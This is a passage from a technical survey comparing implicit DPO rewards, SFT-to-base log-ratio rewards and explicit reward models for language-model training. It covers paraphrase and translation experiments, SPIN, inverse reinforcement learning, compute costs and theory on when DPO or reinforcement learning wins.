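Every correct response scores δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response has risen by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy produces one at most about once in 45 million.

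The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Each prompt described a network of 10 points. The preferred response listed the points in an order that forms such a route, and the rejected response listed them in an order that doesn't. The experiment used 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, and training started from Pythia 1B.

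| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | – | 0 |

The scorers' test accuracies differ by only two or three examples, so the scorers are best treated as equal. To test generation, the researchers sampled one answer for each of the 1,200 prompts, and none was correct. If a network has just one valid route, a random ordering of its points succeeds about once in 180,000 attempts. A model 10 times better than chance would still probably fail on all 1,200 prompts, so the result doesn't show that training left the model's ability to find routes unchanged. It does show that a model can rank almost perfectly without solving the problem at any useful rate.

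This refutes the claim that implicit models rank badly because they must learn to generate. The workshop paper's claim about capacity could still hold for small models or large datasets, but it can't explain the gap in the experiments below, where implicit models ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly and still did worse than explicit models on new pairs. The difficulty of generation may still affect how well DPO-trained policies write, but Razin and colleagues take no firm position on this.

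### Why the exact words matter

Their own explanation starts with what one training step does to the score of a response that isn't in the training data. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that training changes only the last layer of each model. Let h(x, y) be the hidden state after prompt x and response y. One step on a preference pair changes the explicit score of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by

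η · g · h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ]

Here η is the learning rate and g is the weight σ( r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w) ). The product of two hidden states is large when they point in similar directions, so the score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states capture much of a response's meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response should also rise, even if the two share no words.

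The implicit reward changes through individual tokens. The formula compares every token a in the new response with every token b in the training response, and multiplies the similarity of the hidden states just before them by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) · π(v | context of b)

The results for the preferred response add to the reward, and those for the rejected response subtract from it. ρ is positive when the two tokens are the same and tends to be negative when they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of another answer with the same meaning.

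Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and training compares only "Yes" with "No". Training the implicit model raises the raw score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The explicit model's hidden state is a single number that measures agreement, and training raises the weight on that number from 0 to 1.

| Answer | π_ref | π after training | Log-ratio | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
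| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| "Certainly" | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.57 | 0.9 |
| "No" | 0.15 | 0.03 | −1.57 | −1.0 |
| "Nope" | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.57 | −0.9 |

Both reward models rank the training pair correctly. The explicit model also scores "Certainly" far above "Nope", but the implicit model gives them the same reward because training shifted the same proportion of each one's probability to "Yes".

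A second theorem generalises the example. If responses are one token long and only the last layer is trained, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from the training responses stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually ranks every new pair correctly if the best linear boundary between preferred and rejected hidden states would do so, which means its accuracy depends on how well the hidden states already separate good responses from bad ones.

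These assumptions are restrictive. Real training also changes the hidden states, which could raise "Certainly" along with "Yes". Im and Li proved in 2025 that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same, so their theorem covers reworded questions but not new ones.

The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns raw token scores into probabilities, and reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective. In the formula above, removing the softmax would leave ρ at 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others. Training would then stop lowering the scores of synonyms, though it still wouldn't raise them through the last layer. The paper also attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies and rare tokens, which partly matches Razin and colleagues' explanation that the problem comes from scoring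 individual tokens.

Gopalan and colleagues describe a mismatch between the true reward and what a policy can represent. This mismatch doesn't depend on wording, so the same model could have both problems.

### The paraphrase test

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction on simple responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating every layer, and then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

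| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far below guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that consistently put the paraphrases in the wrong order. They may have learned to penalise responses that begin with "My", which would produce this reversal. Half of the original rejected responses begin that way, as do both paraphrases of agreement, but none of the original preferred responses do.

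That would still be a failure caused by superficial wording, which didn't mislead the explicit models. But the test used only two paraphrases on each side, so the 2% accuracy shouldn't be taken as typical. Different opening words might have brought it nearer 50%.

### Rewording, translation and new subjects

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested the reward models on 200 held-out pairs, on the same pairs with responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish by GPT-4.1, and on math and code pairs. In the other setting, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect math solutions. They trained each model three times and checked that both kinds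 of reward model fitted the training pairs about equally well.

The next table gives average accuracies and reward margins. The margin is the absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards on that test set.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Margin, explicit | Margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
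| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit reward models rank responses more accurately than implicit ones when the wording changes, but implicit models are at least as accurate when the subject changes. Results on individual test sets are less clear-cut. The results below are for models trained on UltraFeedback. Each win is one of 18 comparisons, and gaps of up to 1 point count as ties.

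| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Wins, explicit / implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% / 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% / 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% / 11% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% / 0% |
| *RewardBench*, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% / 78% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% / 39% |
| *RewardBench*, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% / 72% |

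Explicit models were more accurate than implicit models by 10.6 points on the original responses and 10.8 on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing lowered accuracy about equally for both kinds. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, and their lead shrank to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. If shared words were all that mattered, translation should have hurt the implicit models more, because it removes nearly all of the shared words.

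Razin and colleagues argue that even the original test responses differ in wording from the training responses, which would explain the gap that exists before any paraphrasing. That is plausible, but it means these chat results are clearer evidence of a general advantage for explicit models than of the proposed cause.

After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models ranked only 51.5% of *RewardBench*'s mathematics pairs correctly, while the explicit models ranked 98.8% correctly. Razin and colleagues classify the shift between the two datasets as a change of wording, since both contain mathematics. Yet when trained on general chat, implicit models scored 73.7% on the same pairs and explicit models only 51.3%. Such large swings suggest that the rankings of many test pairs depend on some surface feature, such as length or layout.

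The implicit models' advantage on new subjects comes mainly from that one mathematics set and from code, where they led in both settings (83.0% to 75.4%, and 74.0% to 60.4% after training on mathematics). The advantage doesn't hold for all unfamiliar material. Lin and colleagues found explicit models more accurate when the material changed from Reddit posts to news articles, though their study didn't cover code or reasoning.

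The two studies' results also conflict on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no difference. Razin and colleagues made five passes over only 2,000 chat pairs, until the models ranked nearly all of them correctly. This training may have encouraged the models to memorise particular words more than the one or two passes in the earlier study did.

Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B help narrow down the cause. The pattern held across different learning rates and values of β. Removing the reference policy and using log π(y|x) alone as the implicit reward didn't change it either, so subtracting a baseline doesn't create the gap. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response, instead of using only the last one, also didn't remove the explicit models' advantage.

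Razin and colleagues also trained the six models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward was 71.4% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66.6% accurate on its reworded versions, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. It is also a token probability, but the token is always "Yes", whatever words the response contains. This is good evidence that implicit rewards are less accurate because they score the response's own tokens, not because they use probabilities.

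### What a larger reward margin is worth

Explicit models had the larger average margin in all six rows of the first table. Margins matter in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from differences between rewards. Razin and colleagues proved in earlier work that if all the responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the objective is almost flat and training is slow. Two reward models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how quickly they train a policy.

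The margin doesn't depend on which response scores higher, so a large margin isn't necessarily good. Explicit models trained on mathematics had an average margin of 0.76 on new subjects, where their accuracy was 50.5%. A policy would learn from those differences even though about half of them rank the wrong response higher.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the comparison less direct. The standard deviation is computed across prompts, so a reward model whose rewards vary widely between prompts gets a smaller normalised margin, even if it separates the responses to each prompt well. Log-ratio rewards could vary this way when some prompts need much longer answers than others, because they are summed over tokens. Comparing how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt would be more informative for training.

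### What carries over to the ratio of an SFT model to its base model

All the implicit models in these two studies were trained on preference annotations, whereas the coherent reward, log π_SFT − log π_base, comes from a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Applying the findings to this reward is therefore an inference, and some parts of the argument apply to it better than others.

The first theorem applies fully to SFT models, because it concerns what a log-ratio can express, regardless of how the model was trained. An SFT model's log-ratio can rank a good answer highly even if the model couldn't write that answer. But supervised fine-tuning never shows the model a bad answer, so its objective doesn't directly train the log-ratio to separate good answers from bad ones.

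The effect of individual words also carries over to fine-tuning, where a step on a demonstration affects other responses through the same coefficients ρ, but with no rejected response to subtract. In the four-answer example, a small step on the demonstration "Yes", again training only the last layer, changes the log-ratios per unit of step size by 0.345 for "Yes", −0.255 for "Nope", −0.305 for "No" and −0.405 for "Certainly". "Certainly" ends up with the lowest reward even though it is a correct synonym, because fine-tuning lowers the most probable alternatives the most.

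A large and varied set of demonstrations should reduce this effect, since some will contain "Certainly" and changes in the hidden states can raise the probabilities of similar answers together. The Tulu v2 mixture used for the coherent reward has about 326,000 examples, while the chat experiment used 2,000 pairs. Experiments would be needed to measure how much variety helps.

The second theorem doesn't transfer as it stands. Its proof relies on comparing two responses, which leaves the last-layer weights of unseen tokens unchanged. Fine-tuning on demonstrations lowers the raw scores of those tokens by different amounts, so accuracy on them could be above or below 50%. The measured accuracies don't transfer either, because they depend on the preference data.

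There is also a theoretical argument for reading a reward from an SFT model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring a reward from expert behaviour. It then derives a reward from the SFT model's log-probabilities relative to a baseline, and shows that the reward's error is bounded by how far the model's behaviour is from the expert's. The bound weights text by how often the policies produce it, so it gives little assurance about responses with unusual wording.

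Subtracting a baseline still matters here, although it made little difference to the gap in Razin and colleagues' experiment. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that log π_SFT, used alone as a reward for open-ended writing, is biased towards trivial text. Its remedy combines the fine-tuned specialist with a generalist model. Preference training can adjust a policy's own probabilities to offset such a bias because it compares good and bad responses, which fine-tuning on demonstrations does not do.

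### Direct tests of the ratio

Xu, Xu and colleagues (*Dr. SoW*, 2024) measured how accurately this ratio ranks responses. They used three public models from the Mistral 7B family: the base model, an SFT model called OpenHermes 2.5, and a DPO model called Nous Hermes 2. The table compares the accuracy of these models' log-ratios on *RewardBench* with that of RM-Mistral-7B, the strongest explicit reward model they found in that class.

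| Reward | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT against base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO against base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO against SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Explicit reward model | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |

(The four scores in the second row average 72.6, but the paper gives 71.9.)

The SFT-to-base ratio ranked 67.0% of pairs correctly on average, although neither model was trained on preferences. That is well above guessing and 13.4 points below the explicit reward model. The training data weren't matched, so the scoring rule may account for only part of the gap.

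The log-ratio reward scored 79.6% on ordinary chat, slightly below the 80.4% that Shamima measured for always picking the longer response. But it can't simply be measuring length, because it scored 65.6% on Chat-Hard, where picking the longer response scores 29.4%. It also beat the explicit reward model on Chat-Hard by 5 points.

Safety was its weakest category, at 52.8%, barely above chance. The demonstrations may have contained few refusals, in which case the ratio after fine-tuning would contain little information about when to refuse. Developers should therefore test a coherent reward on safety pairs before using it on sensitive prompts.

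The weakness also affects the second row, because the log-ratio of the DPO model to the base model is the sum of the other two log-ratios (see the section on the reference policy). Adding the part from supervised fine-tuning lowered the DPO reward's safety accuracy from 82.4% to 62.8%, though it raised the Chat-Hard score. For this family, the SFT model was the better baseline overall.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite with models trained through several rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's model as its reference. Subtracting the base model's log-probability gave higher accuracy than subtracting that of the previous round's model. They take this as evidence against the theory behind DPO rewards. But subtracting the latest reference's log-probability leaves out what the model learned in earlier rounds, as with TR-DPO's updated references.

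Across 221 pairs of Mistral and Llama models, the log-ratio reward's accuracy rose with the difference between the two models' Arena-Hard scores and fell to about 50% when the scores were nearly equal. Developers can compare these scores as a quick first check. If fine-tuning barely improved the model's answers, the log-ratio reward probably won't rank responses well. The check is rough because a model can improve on Arena-Hard without improving on safety or on the developer's own task.

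Accuracy also depends on the prompt that both models receive. When Xu and colleagues added criteria and examples suited to each type of question, the accuracy of the DPO-to-SFT ratio rose from 77.2% to 82.6%, above that of the explicit model. The types were safety, code and mathematics, and difficult chat. They closely match the benchmark's categories, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

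## Human annotation, compute and training results compared

DPO learns its implicit reward from the same preference annotations as an explicit reward model, but it doesn't need a separate reward network. The coherent reward needs no preference annotations, but someone has to write the demonstrations. The policy shift needs an earlier reinforcement learning run with its own reward, such as one from checking answers against a key. Explicit reward models don't always need human preference annotations either. Developers can train them on demonstrations or an AI judge's labels, or replace them with automatic checks.

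### Learning an explicit reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) formulates this for language models as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best policy for the current reward under a KL penalty. The outer problem is to adjust the reward so that this policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible.

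By the formula for the best policy, the log-probability of a demonstration y is

log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The outer problem's gradient is therefore

(1/β) · ( ∇r(x, y) − E[ ∇r(x, y′) ] )

where the average runs over responses y′ that the current policy generates. Each update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers.

In the bee example, suppose the demonstration is "Honey and wax", β = 1 and every reward starts at zero. The policy then equals the reference, which gives "Nectar", "Honey" and "Honey and wax" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first step changes their rewards in the proportions −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. "Honey" loses reward even though it is correct, because the policy produces it and it isn't the demonstrated answer.

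If the reward could take any value, this procedure would have the same solution as supervised fine-tuning, since both maximise the probability of the demonstrations. Any advantage must come from limits on the reward or from how the networks generalise. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses and one demonstration, where supervised fine-tuning raises the demonstration's probability to 100%. If the reward is limited to between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the demonstration gets 58% and the other responses get 21% each.

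In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn the nested problems into a training loop. The policy writes a response to each demonstration prompt. A reward model then trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response and the policy's response as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on that reward, and the loop repeats with the new policy's responses. Li, Li and colleagues estimate that their explicit version takes about as long as two supervised fine-tuning runs plus the time to generate a response to every prompt, which is roughly what standard RLHF takes. They ran only one round of it in their experiments.

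Zeng and colleagues applied two rounds to a Mistral 7B SFT model, using demonstrations from UltraChat, a dialogue dataset. The model's average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 60.0% to 62.8%. Its score on MT-Bench, a chat test that an AI judge marks out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. The reward model averaged 69.8% on *RewardBench*. Xu and colleagues measured a slightly lower 67.0% for the log-ratio of another Mistral 7B SFT model to its base, which required no reward training. Both were near chance on safety, where the reward model scored 48.9%. The comparison is only rough because the demonstrations differed, but it gives little reason to expect a separate reward network to make up for what demonstrations leave out.

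The experiments also relied on preference labels, although the method does not require them. For a summarisation test, Zeng and colleagues took 10,000 demonstrations from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The loop raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the larger model from 24% to 33%. Li, Li and colleagues tested their explicit version on human-preferred responses from a preference dataset. They kept the 10,000 that a preference-trained reward model scored highest, then used the same reward model for evaluation. These results show that the method can learn more from good demonstrations than supervised fine-tuning does, but preference labels had helped to produce or select those demonstrations.

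### SPIN and its assumption about demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), described in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), follows a similar loop without a separate reward network. In each round, the previous round's model first writes a response to every demonstration prompt. The new model then trains on the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred response, the previous model's response as the rejected one, and the previous model as the reference policy.

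Chen and colleagues used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations to raise a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's average on the same six tests from 58.1 to 63.2. A DPO model trained with 62,000 additional preference pairs had a comparable average. Li, Li and colleagues ran two rounds on the same model and raised its average from 59.5 to 61.0.

SPIN is closely related to supervised fine-tuning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the loss is linear and the rejected responses come from the current policy, SPIN's average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over its own samples is zero, and the rejected responses contribute nothing to the average update. In practice, SPIN uses a nonlinear loss and samples rejected responses from the model as it was at the start of the round.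 Its average update initially has the same direction as that of supervised fine-tuning because every pair has the same weight, then moves away from that direction as the weights become unequal.

SPIN assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's answer, which is false when the two are equally good. In a spreadsheet example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 produce the same result, but SPIN penalises whichever one isn't in the demonstration. The paper runs the formulas to distinguish real errors from differences in style, but developers have no such test for most chat answers.

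The assumption also fails once the model performs as well as the demonstrators. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that if the two responses are identical, the loss is constant and every policy is optimal. If the responses differ but are equally good, leaving the model unchanged would minimise the loss with unlimited data. On a finite dataset, however, the loss can keep falling as the model memorises the demonstrations' wording.

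In the T-SPIN paper's experiments, SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at an average of 41.1 over ten tests in the third round and fell to 40.6 by the fifth. T-SPIN, the paper's own method, drops the reference policy and adds a comparison between the model's recent responses and those it wrote before training. It reached 43.5 with 50,000 demonstrations, compared with 42.0 for supervised fine-tuning on 200,000. IFEval accounts for 1.2 points of that 1.5-point lead.

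SPIN can also improve a model's answers while the model's log-ratio ranks answers badly. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, one round of SPIN raised the MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.16, but the model's implicit reward ranked only 43.8% of *RewardBench* pairs correctly. After the second round, the MT-Bench score was 3.29 and the ranking accuracy was 38.9%, so the run had broken down by then. The first-round result is more informative because it shows that training a model to distinguish demonstrations from its own text doesn't necessarily teach it to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

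### AI judges, automatic checks and rewards from a single model

AI-generated preference labels work with either scoring rule, because DPO and explicit reward models take the same kind of pair. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of AI feedback: a numerical score, a choice between two answers, and a written critique. It warns that AI feedback relies on an unverified assumption that the judge model's opinion matches human values, and that the model being trained can inherit the judge's stylistic biases. AI labels require computing time or fees instead of annotators' hours, and they make the developer dependent on the judge. *RLP* (2025) mentions a variant in which the model judges its own candidate answers to create pairs for DPO.

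Pretraining can make an explicit reward model less dependent on labels. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on a large amount of unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on labelled data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, a reward model that learns in pretraining to recognise whether responses come from the same policy. Its score guides training towards a target policy that the developer chooses, so the result depends on that target being good.

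For mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of software tests can replace the reward model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a related option, in which the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded based on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. This needs no program to judge the answer, but someone still has to supply the reference. The model learns nothing if the reward is the probability itself and the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer.

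It is even possible to take a reward from one model, with no fine-tuning and no second model to subtract. Li, Xu and colleagues treat a model's raw token scores as a Q-function and work backwards to the reward for each token. Over a whole response, with the scale set to 1, the rewards add up to

log π(y|x) + V(x)

where V(x) depends only on the prompt. The method therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by raw log-probability, with no baseline to correct for length or common phrases.

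Despite this, the method scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, another ranking benchmark, against 70.1% for the best explicit reward model in the comparison. It scored 49.4% on the benchmark's hardest pairs. These results don't show that a base model contains an equally good reward, because the scorer was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned as an assistant. The theory covers models trained by next-token prediction, and an assistant's later training may have included preference data.

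Li, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own log-probabilities, which raised its average on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. With the same model as the anchor and β = 1, the best policy squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. In the bee example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), so the wrong answer becomes more common because it was already the most probable. This training helps when the model's most probable answers are right. It may also suppress rambling, which the original model does in the paper's example. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's biases, and they prove that repeating it brings no further gain.

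### The accounting for 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and every network has 7 billion parameters. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one, so each network takes 112 GB in training or 14 GB when frozen. The table leaves out the memory for intermediate calculations and generated text. It covers only the final stage of each route, so it also excludes supervised fine-tuning and reward model training.

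| Route | Labels for 10,000 prompts | Networks in training / frozen | Memory | Frozen-model passes per response | Can it use unlabelled prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10,000 preference annotations | 1 / 1 | 126 GB | 1 | No |
| Explicit reward model with PPO | 10,000 preference annotations | 2 / 2 | 252 GB | 2 | Yes |
| Coherent reward with PPO | 10,000 demonstrations | 2 / 2 | 252 GB | 2 | Yes |
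| Reward learned from demonstrations, with PPO | 10,000 demonstrations | 2 / 2 | 252 GB | 2 | Yes, to train the policy |
| SPIN | 10,000 demonstrations | 1 / 1 | 126 GB | 1 | No |
| Policy shift | None, but an earlier run needed a reward | 1 / 3 | 154 GB | 3 | Yes |
| One model's log-probability with GRPO | None | 1 / 1 | 126 GB | 1 | Yes |
| Automatic check with GRPO and a KL penalty | 10,000 answers or sets of tests | 1 / 1 | 126 GB | 1 | No |

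The coherent reward removes the need to collect preference annotations and train a reward model, but it saves no memory or forward passes during reinforcement learning. Training with an explicit reward model requires two frozen networks, the reward model and the reference policy. The coherent reward also requires two, provided one of them doubles as the reference policy.

A smaller explicit reward model would need less compute. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. A log-ratio can also be computed from small models, as in Direct-OPD, but it still requires two of them.

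The developer can reduce DPO's memory use further by computing the reference policy's log-probabilities for all 20,000 responses in advance, storing them and unloading the reference model. This leaves only the 112 GB for the policy. The developer can do the same within each round of SPIN, but must first generate 10,000 new responses.

The compute comparison changes when a developer uses the reward to choose among finished answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists this kind of filtering as one reason to have a reward model. With eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, an explicit reward model needs 80,000 passes and a log-ratio needs 160,000. If the later model in the ratio wrote the answers, the software can save that model's log-probabilities during generation, which reduces the log-ratio's total to 80,000 passes.

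Producing a demonstration usually takes more work than annotating a preference, but a developer may already have demonstrations or be able to generate them with another model.

### DPO against reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model

Swamy and colleagues kept the optimiser and the human data fixed, whereas comparisons of trained models often change both along with the scoring rule. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting DPO and an explicit reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and preference annotations. They then used the reward model to rank 25 new responses to each prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This online version beat ordinary DPO across three runs of each, with GPT-4o as the judge.

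A further online round, with no new human labels, also improved a policy that had already finished DPO. To control for the extra training steps, the researchers compared this round with a second pass of ordinary DPO. They found the same advantage when they measured their training objective directly, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the annotations it learned from. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate, which suggests that unlabelled prompts alone don't add much. Training on a narrower set of responses, all from the SFT model, didn't remove the benefit of the extra round.

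Their preferred explanation is that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy. Learning the reward first restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The success of small reward models fits this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because Razin and colleagues' test with Hamiltonian cycles suggests that difficulty in generating answers doesn't by itself make DPO's reward worse.

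In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) derive what should happen with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, and the result depends on what the networks can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
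| **Policy network can't** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy is limited, reinforcement learning can still use the correct reward to find the best available policy, while DPO can produce a worse one, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses. If only the reward model is limited, reinforcement learning optimizes an incorrect reward, which DPO doesn't use. If both are limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

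Shi and colleagues tested these cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. Reinforcement learning outperformed online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. Reinforcement learning did worse when they applied both restrictions, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

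They interpret earlier comparisons the same way. In the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO when PPO used a relatively weak reward model, while PPO outperformed DPO in two 2024 studies with better reward signals. This explanation is after the fact, but it accounts for results that otherwise seem to conflict.

Shi and colleagues argue that learning from limited data is harder for DPO than for an explicit reward model. DPO's token scores have to capture the value of everything that might follow, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities. DPO may therefore have to learn a function of all d features even when the reward depends on only k of them. In a two-token task, they prove that an explicit reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, where n is the number of annotated pairs, but DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n.

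The explicit model's theoretical advantage over DPO may be modest in practice. In one cited finding, 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. If 5% of 4,096 features matter (d = 4,096, k ≈ 205), k log(d) is about 1,700, so the advantage is a factor of about 2.4, ignoring unknown constants. The proof also relies on an estimator restricted to k features, which is generally impractical to compute. The practical alternative has a guaranteed error proportional to √(k log(d)/n). Where the limit on DPO applies (n of at least about d²), that guarantee is no better than DPO's limit, so it doesn't establish an advantage.

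Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from experiments. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the explicit model did better than the log-ratio reward as the data became scarcer, for both preferences they tested. A developer with few annotations therefore has some reason to train an explicit reward model, even if they then use it to rank pairs for training the final policy with a DPO loss.

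### What demonstrations can't teach a reward

A reward learned only from demonstrations measures how much an answer resembles them, because nobody has marked any answer as bad. If every demonstration is correct and opens with a friendly greeting, both features identify a demonstration equally well, so the data don't show whether a blunt correct answer is better than a friendly wrong one. A few preference annotations on such pairs would show which is better.

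SPIN and inverse reinforcement learning train against rejected responses, but they label each response by who wrote it, regardless of its quality. Training therefore teaches the reward to penalise whatever distinguishes the model's responses from the demonstrators', whether that is a typical mistake or a harmless habit of phrasing.

Demonstrations also don't show what would be better than the demonstrators' own work. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so comparisons can reward such answers. Even when training uses only demonstrations, a small set of preference annotations kept for testing is a cheap safeguard. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on ranking accuracy is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect, for instance, a reward that is near chance on safety.

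The final table sets out the main routes. Costs are relative to supervised fine-tuning.

| Route | Source of labels | Cost | Known strength | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference annotations from people or an AI judge | Low: one extra frozen model and no new samples | Simple, and unaffected by a weak separate reward model | Less accurate reward when wording changes or data are scarce |
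| Explicit reward model with reinforcement learning | Preference annotations from people or an AI judge | High: reward training, sampling and up to four networks | Scores new samples; online training beat ordinary DPO on the same data | Policies exploit errors in the reward |
| Coherent reward | Demonstrations | High: sampling and up to four networks, but no reward training | Uses new prompts without preference annotations | Amplifies faults that fine-tuning introduced |
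| Explicit reward learned from demonstrations | Demonstrations, with the policy's answers as rejected | High: repeated reward training and reinforcement learning | Gets more from the same demonstrations than fine-tuning | Near chance on safety in one test |
| SPIN | Demonstrations, with the model's answers as rejected | Moderate: new samples each round | Improves an SFT model without a reward network | Penalises equally good answers; can decline after a few rounds |
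| Policy shift | Whatever reward the earlier run used | Moderate, if that run already exists | Small models can improve larger ones | Needs both checkpoints; unreliable on unfamiliar text |
| One model's log-probability | None | Moderate: sampling and one frozen scorer | Needs no labels or reward training | Reinforces the model's existing errors |
| Automatic checks | Answer keys or software tests | Moderate: sampling, with little cost for scoring | Measures correctness directly | Covers only tasks with checkable answers |
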